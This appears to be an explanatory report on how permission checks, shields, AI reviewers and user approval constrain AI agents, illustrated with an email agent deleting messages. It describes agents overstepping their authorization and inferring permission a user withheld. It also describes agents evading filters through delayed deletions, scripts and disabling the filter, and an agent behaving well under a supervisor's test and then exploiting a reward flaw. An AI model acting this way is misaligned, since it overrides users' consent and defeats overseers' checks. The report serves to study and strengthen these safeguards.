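Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why penalties can fail in this way. Because a neural network uses the same parameters in many states, training that makes an action less likely where it is invalid also makes it less likely in states the agent has not visited yet, including those where it is valid. For a simplified network with $n$ actions, they prove that the probability of the action in such a state is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $K$ is the total effect of all training steps so far.

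An email agent could have this problem if it starts training by deleting without permission and receiving large penalties. With four actions and $K = 5$, the probability that it deletes the first time it has permission is at most 0.17%. A mask avoids this because the agent never tries the forbidden deletions.

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a network to predict which actions are valid, for use when no exact mask is available. The agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the exact one. That is good enough for a game, but a predicted mask sometimes lets an invalid action through, so it can't replace a permission check.

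### A deletion that runs an hour later

Suppose the mail program has a clean-up function that deletes the forty newsletters an hour after the agent starts it, and nobody can cancel it. The agent could start the clean-up and then ask the user for permission, expecting a yes within the hour. A filter that checks only the "delete" action would allow this, because starting the clean-up doesn't immediately delete anything.

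To compute the shield, we work backwards from the deletion in ten-minute steps, assuming for now that the user never revokes a grant. If the clean-up deletes the messages without a grant, the agent has committed a breach, so we mark that state. If there is still no grant ten minutes earlier, we mark that state too, because the agent can ask again but can't make the user answer before the deletion. We mark the states with no grant and 20 to 60 minutes left for the same reason. Before the clean-up starts, the agent can avoid a breach by not starting it, so we leave that state unmarked.

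The shield must block "start the clean-up" until the user says yes, because it is too late to block anything once the clean-up is running.

If the user can revoke permission, the shield must be stricter still. The user might grant permission and revoke it half an hour later, when nobody can stop the deletion. The shield must prevent every possible violation, however unlikely, so it never lets the agent start the clean-up, even with permission.

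A cancel button that works until ten minutes before the deletion would let the agent start the clean-up before asking for permission, because it could still cancel. At the ten-minute mark, the shield would allow only "cancel" unless the user had said yes. But the user could still revoke permission in the last ten minutes, so the shield would have to cancel every clean-up unless the user agreed that permission becomes final at the ten-minute mark.

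A simpler design would have the clean-up program check the permission automaton just before it deletes anything, so the shield would not need to block the start.

### The conditions of the guarantee

The proof applies only if the model includes everything that can happen. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the agent wins automatically if something happens that the model rules out, so from then on the shield may allow any action. Suppose the model treats moving a message to the trash as harmless, but the mail provider empties the trash after 30 days. The shield lets the agent move the newsletters there without asking, and the provider deletes them a month later. Including events that never happen is a safer mistake because it only makes the shield stricter. A model can also become wrong after it is finished.

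The system must also correctly detect when permission has been granted. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognizes the obstacle.

Every route to a deletion must pass through the shield. A shield on the "delete" button doesn't prevent deletions if the agent can write a mailbox rule that deletes incoming newsletters, run a script, or hand the job to another agent. The designer has to list these routes, which is much harder when the agent is a language model that can run arbitrary code.

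Finally, the agent must always have a safe action. For the permission rule alone, it can leave the messages where they are.

### Deadlock and default actions

A second rule can forbid this safe action. Suppose the agent must also keep the mailbox from filling up. If the mailbox is full and the user is away, deleting messages breaks the permission rule and waiting breaks the storage rule. This leaves the agent in a deadlock, with no allowed action.

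Solving the game in advance shows whether the agent can avoid this. If it can pause the newsletter subscriptions, the shield makes it do so while there is still space. If it can't, the user might stay silent until the mailbox is full, so even the starting state is outside the winning region and no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to relax the requirements. For instance, the designer could allow the mailbox to fill up.

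An agent can also leave the winning region because the model was wrong. Könighofer and colleagues recommend that the agent then fall back on either a preset action (such as landing a drone) or the least risky action available. The obvious default for the email agent is to delete nothing, but if a process is already running, the agent should cancel it if it can.

### What a shield cannot promise

The shield does not ensure that the agent ever asks for permission, because an agent that does nothing never breaks the permission rule. The rule is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up in a finite log. "The agent eventually asks" is a liveness property, and no finite log can prove that it was violated, because the agent might still ask later.

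Under some assumptions, a shield can still help with a liveness property by keeping the agent out of states where the goal has become impossible. For example, it could stop the agent from closing the task before it has asked for permission. If the agent sometimes picks at random among the allowed actions, it will eventually ask.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A shield can enforce "the agent asks within a day of finding the newsletters" by allowing only "ask" when the day is nearly over. "The user answers within a day" is also a safety property, but no shield can enforce it because the answer is up to the user.

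The designer can, however, limit how long the agent waits. After a day without an answer, the request expires and the agent leaves the messages alone. If one request in five gets no answer, and the user otherwise agrees 60% of the time, asking and obeying earns an average reward of $-1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 3.8$ instead of 5. The agent gets less done but still commits no breaches.

### Shields that allow some risk

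A shield that prepares for every possible event can be too cautious. It blocks the uncancellable clean-up even if only one user in a thousand revokes permission within the hour. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model of how likely each event is, and allows actions whose risk is low enough.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let $v(a)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after action $a$. The shield allows $a$ if

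$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a'),$$

where $\delta$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent can take up to twice the smallest possible risk. This shield never causes a deadlock, because the safest action always passes, whereas a fixed limit on risk might block every action. But if the safest action has no risk at all, the shield blocks every action that has any. The email agent can always leave the messages alone, so this shield would still block the clean-up.

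Small risks can add up when a shield applies the same risk limit at every step. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an agent that takes four steps and should have at most a 10% chance of a violation overall. At each step, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. It allows the risky action at every later step for the same reason. An agent that takes all four risks has a $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ chance of a violation.

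A shield can prevent this by keeping track of earlier risks. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

In an email version of their proof, an agent receives either newsletters or receipts, with equal probability, and a rule lets it delete them without asking in at most half of all runs. The agent may therefore delete one kind without asking, but not both. When it tries to delete newsletters, the shield has no way to check whether it would also have deleted receipts. If the shield blocks the deletion, it may interfere with a policy that was within the limit. If the shield allows deletion in both cases, the agent may delete without asking in every run, which exceeds the limit. The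 shield therefore needs a division of the risk between the two cases that is fixed in advance.

Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep the probability of failure within a set limit and gradually allow more actions based on what the agent tries to do. In one test, an agent had to serve requests before its battery ran out, with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. Without a shield, it failed 47.9% of the time. An older probabilistic shield blocked nothing, so the failure rate stayed the same. A shield that allowed no risk prevented all failures but let through only 77.1% of the agent's choices. One of the new shields let through 84.8%, with a failure rate of 5.0%.

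When the limit is zero, this conflict disappears, and a shield can guarantee the rule without interfering with any safe policy. A permission rule that allows no breaches is therefore easier to shield than one with a budget of 0.1 breaches per run.

### The cost of large environments

The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. Jansen and colleagues estimate that one Pac-Man maze has about $10^{50}$ states. They reduced this to about $10^{12}$ by leaving out which dots Pac-Man had eaten, since the dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches him. They also handled each ghost separately and looked only ten steps ahead. The largest shield still took about six hours to compute on a single processor core.

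On a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate from 4% to 84%. On the largest board, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, which looked ten steps ahead and so could not keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Similarly, a shield that looked only 30 minutes ahead would let the email agent start the one-hour clean-up.

If no action affects more than one batch, the designer can also give each batch its own small shield instead of computing a single shield for the email agent that covers every combination of permission states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, split larger problems into connected parts and compute the shields in parallel. Their method is for agents that can't observe the whole state, a limitation that makes shields much harder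 to compute.

According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Guarantees about probabilities are still mostly limited to smaller problems. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests in environments with up to about 100,000 states, and the largest model in Heck and colleagues' tests had about 87,000. Their new shields could check at least 700 actions per second and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

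Shields are also becoming easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes the risk of every action from a model and a rule, then turns the results into a mask for standard training programs. In a test with slippery ground next to lava, shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% allowed only a few violations. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

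## How well do permission checks work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "delete_email" and a message number, and a separate program runs the call. That program can check every call before running it. A formal shield would need a model of everything a call might do, which is rarely available when the agent can run arbitrary code. Most agents therefore rely on simpler action filters: fixed rules, a second AI model that reviews each call, or a prompt that asks the user for permission.

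### The path of a tool call

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, combines all of these. In its "auto mode", an AI reviewer replaces most of the prompts that users would otherwise have to answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes through these steps:

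1. The model proposes the command as a tool call.
2. Fixed rules apply first. Tools that only read or search run immediately, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. Users can add rules of their own. Deleting branches on a server matches none of the built-in exceptions, so the call goes to review.
3. A classifier, which is a second language model, gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
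4. If the answer is yes, the classifier examines the same call again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer decides.
5. If the classifier allows the call, the command runs. Another program scans the output for planted instructions before the agent reads it.
6. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

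Here the classifier should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In manual mode, the system prompts the user instead of using the classifier.

The second look at step 4 reduces false alarms. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the one-word answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

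### Asking that the model can skip

An agent may also ask for permission because its developer trained it to. This is a soft safeguard, because nothing outside the model stops an action if the model fails to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask before actions that affect the world, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. Among critical actions, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to document access, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

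Suppose the email agent asks in 91% of runs, obeys the answer, and deletes without asking in the other 9%. It commits 0.09 breaches per run, just under the constrained MDP's budget of 0.1. In 3.6% of runs ($0.09 \times 0.4$), it deletes messages that the user wanted to keep. But the 91% rate was measured on one set of test cases and may not hold on others.

The same product had one safeguard that did not depend on the model requesting permission. "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was working in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account.

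OpenAI has since made the trained behaviour easier to adjust. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model learns to follow a confirmation policy written in its instructions, so OpenAI or an app developer can change which actions need confirmation without retraining the model. The policy still has no effect unless the model follows it.

The newer figures measure how often a model oversteps, rather than how often it asks. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, while its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. Tenten, a developer site, gives results from another OpenAI test, in which the models operated a computer:

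| Model | Unintended behaviour, model alone | With an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The reviewer removed about four fifths of the older model's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of the newer model's. Better training reduced unintended behaviour more than the reviewer did, and the reviewer had more difficulty catching what remained. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use for misbehaviour.

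### Fixed rules, AI reviewers and users

The most systematic comparison of checks outside the model comes from Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They reviewed 21 proposed systems in which users can set permissions, and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The main options compare as follows:

| Check | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The same call always gets the same answer, and no argument can change it | Somebody has to write the rule exactly |
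| AI reviewer | It can handle cases that no rule anticipated, without interrupting the user | It makes mistakes, attackers can fool it, and users often cannot tell how it decides |
| User approval | The decision comes from the person entitled to make it | Frequent prompts take time, and people stop reading them |

Michael and Roesner examined 21 systems, looking for ones that ask little of the user, state their rules formally, and enforce them without relying on AI. Each feature appears in about half of the systems, but no system has all three. None comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

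Commercial agents did better on changing permissions, with exceptions. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke its access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when the user returned.

They also found that the commercial agents tended towards extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, didn't let users set any permissions, so it could open Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an AI reviewer that users could switch on, but only for all tools at once.

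### A rule that code can enforce

One of the 21 systems shows how far fixed rules can go. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a filter that compares each tool call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. If no rule allows a call, the filter blocks it. For an email agent with permission to delete forty newsletters, numbered 101 to 140, the rules could look like this in a simplified version of Progent's notation:

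```
forbid delete_email when { folder == "Receipts" }
allow  delete_email when { 101 <= id and id <= 140 }
```

Rules that forbid a call take priority. If message 120 is in the Receipts folder, the filter blocks its deletion and gives the agent an error with the reason. The agent can then continue with the other messages.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. This brings back the risk that a planted instruction in an email persuades the model to loosen the rules. Progent therefore checks each update with a solver, a program that can determine whether any call satisfies a set of logical conditions. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

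$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other update needs approval. If the user writes "keep number 115", the new policy is narrower and applies at once. If an email contains the words "the user agrees to delete everything", the model may propose a wider policy, but the solver detects the change and holds it for approval. In terms of the permission automaton, an approved expansion is a grant and a narrowing is a revocation.

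Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails, web pages and other sources contain planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, the approver in this test accepted every request to expand the agent's permissions, so the protection came from the narrow rules the model wrote, not from anyone refusing a request. The initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a real user would have had few prompts to read.

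Progent enforces its rules exactly, but the rules may be wrong. If the model misreads the user's request and writes a rule that allows deleting messages 101 to 410, the filter will permit every deletion. A user can choose to review the first policy as well as every expansion. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only allowed calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over another.

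A rule can also send a decision to the user. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must ask before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. The rule has a trigger (a transfer), a check (the recipient is not family) and a response (ask the user). In tests with a simulated household robot, such rules stopped every hazardous task, and the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the kinds of hazard being tested, so the result applies to dangers that the designer already knows about.

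### When people approve almost everything

User approval works only if people read the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by an outside vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

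Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers also became less careful over time, an effect known as approval fatigue. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

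Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code was not theirs. But real users do not seem very careful either, since they approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The planted command is better evidence, because every tester should have rejected it.

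Users do push back on other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may only want a different approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice a danger. Still, users see a plan once, in plain language, before any work is done. An email agent could likewise ask once about forty newsletters instead of forty times, as long as it makes clear whether any of the emails are receipts.

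Approval fatigue does not show up in the breach count. Suppose the email agent always asks before deleting messages and obeys the answer, but a tired user notices only 5% of the requests they would want to refuse and approves the rest. The user wants to keep the messages in 40% of runs, so the agent deletes them against the user's wishes in 38% of runs ($0.4 \times 0.95$). The log records no breaches because the user approved every deletion.

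Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

Anthropic commissioned another test, which used planted instructions, from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average without permission checks, so almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

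### Where the AI reviewer fails

Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone too far. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each rewording made the classifier worse overall. Anthropic advised users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

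*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but did not specify which items the agent could change, how widely, or at what risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

One reason was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files instead, with much the same effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorized actions in these clean-up tasks. Edits inside the project were still exempt in October 2026, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents.

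Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones. On these requests, it was no better than chance at telling whether the user had given permission.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. That choice probably also explains most of the gap between their 81% and the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed in Anthropic's experiment. The planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had said, whereas an unauthorized deletion of newsletters looks as harmless as a permitted one, so a reviewer that is good at detecting danger may not help much.

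Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the spring. It now receives more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, and has a list of actions it should never approve, even at the user's request. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks and found that these and other changes reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The tests focused more on danger than on consent, so the miss rate on ambiguous requests may not have improved as much.

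When an AI reviewer backs up an agent trained to ask permission, their errors are probably correlated. An agent often fails to ask because something the user wrote looks like permission, and the same words can mislead the reviewer. If the email agent fails to ask in 9% of runs and the reviewer misses 17% of unauthorized deletions, the breach rate is probably higher than the 1.5% that independent errors would produce.

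### Letting users write the rules

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the person had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

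One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI reviewer approved some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
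| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that the user approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically reliable only against the group that approved each action. They blocked so few mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

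People were reluctant to commit themselves, even on private information. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, though it would have blocked both unrequested actions without affecting any necessary one. Participants could not have known that when they set the rule, so "ask" may have been a reasonable choice.

Yan's experiment cannot show why people with their own rules approved more. Part of the difference may come from who received the prompts, since participants who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it. The simulation also had no real consequences. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

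The AI reviewer correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved almost half of them. The approved actions were not breaches by this report's definition, because the user gave permission. Some participants may have wanted the cheap travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy.

Even a fixed "never" rule works only if the system recognizes the actions it covers. Yan also built a program that relies on a language model for this, sorting tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

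### Is an AI reviewer's approval the user's permission?

Permission comes from a person, so an AI reviewer cannot create it and can only recognize permission the user has already given. If the user wrote "delete the forty newsletters" and the reviewer allows exactly that, the reviewer has identified the user's permission, as the labelling function does for the permission automaton. Anthropic aims for this by instructing its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

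The classifier sometimes lacks the information to do this well. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. But if the agent asks in an ordinary message whether it may delete the newsletters and the user replies "yes", the classifier receives the reply without the question.

The user's own words also strongly affect what auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to make particular calls. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is usually right if the user wrote the message, but it is a problem when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before it is delegated.

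Turning on auto mode could count as agreeing in advance to whatever the reviewer allows, much as a manager might let an assistant approve small expenses. In the consent model of Apeiron and colleagues, the reviewer's approval could be the condition under which an authorisation is active. But their authorisations also specify a particular effect and resource, while auto mode covers almost anything the agent might try. The argument is more convincing for a narrow delegation, such as letting the reviewer decide which newsletters the agent may archive.

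It is weaker still if the user never chose auto mode. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A user who leaves that setting alone has not taken the clear affirmative step that the EU's guidance requires for consent to data use. Claude Code does apply a similar principle to downloaded projects, which cannot switch on auto mode through their own settings files.

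An AI reviewer can also override a choice the user did make. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for an email tool, but it created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Their request may well have implied a draft, but they had chosen to be asked. The only stricter setting blocked the tool completely.

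The email agent's designer can avoid the confusion by recording the user's approval separately from the reviewer's. Only a message from the user would move the permission automaton to Granted. If the reviewer allows a deletion while the automaton is in Absent, the log should record a breach, even if the user turns out not to mind.

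## What does strong optimization do to each design?

Suppose the email agent can delete messages with a script that the system detects only 5% of the time. With a penalty of 20, using the script without asking is worth $10 - 0.05 \times 20 = 9$. With an action filter that blocks the script 5% of the time, using it is worth $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$. Asking and obeying is worth 5, so under either design the agent does best by using the script without asking.

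A designer who knew about this blind spot could raise the penalty above $b/d$, which is 200 here. A filter has no equivalent setting, and if the agent can retry once after a block, the script is worth almost 10.

The agent learns to use a blind spot only if it comes across it during training. Whether it does depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard training or search pushes the agent toward the highest score. Suppose one training run in 10,000 hits on the script by chance. The chance that at least one run hits on it is then about 10% in 1,000 runs, and it is almost certain to happen in 100,000. Once a run has hit on the script, further training makes the agent more likely to use it because it scores better than obeying.

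*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the Atari game Road Runner, where the player flees a coyote. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked moves that would lose a life on the first level. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. The agent could gain by dying at the right time, because it then repeated the first level, where it scored more than on the second.

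The network kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, where the network failed to recognize the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. A test of the network after ten million frames would have missed this failure. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training data, and the retrained network cut deaths by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

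### If the system detects everything

If a filter blocks every unpermitted deletion, the agent gains nothing by attempting one. More search doesn't help, because there is no way around the filter. The agent can still gain by influencing whether the user grants permission.

Even with perfect detection, a penalty won't deter the agent from any batch worth more than the penalty, and a stronger search is more likely to find such a batch. But if the penalty exceeds every possible gain, harder training should bring the agent closer to obeying.

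Training with a penalty doesn't always teach an agent to avoid a forbidden action completely. In the game Pong, Saunders and colleagues prohibited agents from entering the bottom of the screen. Their blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent they had earlier rewarded for going there. Other agents received only a penalty for entering, and they never completely stopped, even though the penalty was larger than any reward in the game.

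The cause was forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid the zone no longer receives the penalty, so later training can overwrite what it learned. In an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

### A model of blocked actions

How an agent responds to a filter depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this with a modified-action MDP, which adds one part to an ordinary MDP:

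$$(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma).$$

$P_S$ gives the probability of each next state, as $P$ did before. The new part, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that action $a$ actually runs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a filter, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. For an action mask,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

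where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose the email agent would delete with probability 0.7, ask with probability 0.2 and do nothing with probability 0.1. If the filter removes "delete", the agent asks two thirds of the time and does nothing otherwise.

Because $P_A$ depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before deciding what to allow.

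Adding a filter to an MDP can make the main learning methods lead to different policies, whereas in an ordinary MDP they all aim at the same best one. Suppose a filter replaces 90% of unpermitted deletions with "do nothing", and the agent can switch the filter off first, which subtracts 1 from its reward.

**Reward maximization** compares whole policies by the total reward they actually bring. Deleting with the filter on is worth 1, asking and obeying is worth 5, and switching the filter off before deleting is worth 9, so the agent learns to switch off the filter.

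**Q-learning** estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action and assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

$P_A$ does not appear in this equation. The program records the action that ran, so a blocked deletion counts as "do nothing" and does not lower the estimate for "delete". Each deletion that got through earned a reward of 10. The agent therefore assigns a value of 10 to deleting and 9 to switching off the filter first, so it leaves the filter on and keeps trying to delete.

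Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without the filter, provided that every action runs repeatedly in every state. A filter that blocks every unpermitted deletion violates this condition. Because those deletions never run, Q-learning never updates its initial estimates of their value.

**Sarsa** is similar to Q-learning but bases its estimates on the next action under the agent's current policy, even if that isn't the best one. In "virtual" Sarsa, the next action is the one the agent would choose, and the result is the same as for Q-learning. In "empirical" Sarsa, the next action is the one that runs after the filter intervenes, so the agent accounts for blocks at later steps but ignores the filter for the action it is choosing now.

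An agent can get past a filter by changing the situation beforehand, for instance by switching the filter off, or by choosing a form of the action that the filter lets through. The methods differ in which of these they encourage:

| Learning method | Encourages avoiding the filter beforehand? | Encourages slipping an action past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
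| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | No | No |

### What the agents did in tests

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in a small environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. It gets its choice 90% of the time. In the simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops it, and the agent gets a reward of −3.

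For reward maximization, they used an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and moves toward those that score best. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the rewards above:

| Method | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
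| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that behaved properly everywhere would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by passing the test and then exploiting the flaw in the reward where doing so raised its score. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

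In another test, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first pressed a button that disabled the off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while the other two methods pressed it. But ignoring interventions also has a drawback, because an agent that doesn't learn from being blocked also doesn't learn from damage to itself. In the last test, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions were replaced by random ones. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa took the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

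If the email agent is a Q-learner that assigns a value of 10 to deleting without asking and only 9 to asking first, it never learns to ask. The designer wants the agent to learn from being blocked that it should ask, but an agent that can learn this can also learn to switch off the filter.

### Which case is closest to language-model training?

Today's training of language-model agents most resembles reward maximization. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a framework for such training, treats each complete model output as one action and aims for the highest total reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the same goal and says training can pursue it through estimated values, as Q-learning does, or directly by policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs that lead to more reward. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, report that agent training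 has largely moved from learned values to comparing several runs of the same task with one another, as GRPO does.

The result also depends on which action the program records. If it records the tool call that the model wrote, a blocked call counts as an action that achieved nothing. The model can then learn to avoid such calls, either by asking for permission or by finding another route. Langlois and Everitt note that even Q-learning would take interventions into account if it recorded the intended action.

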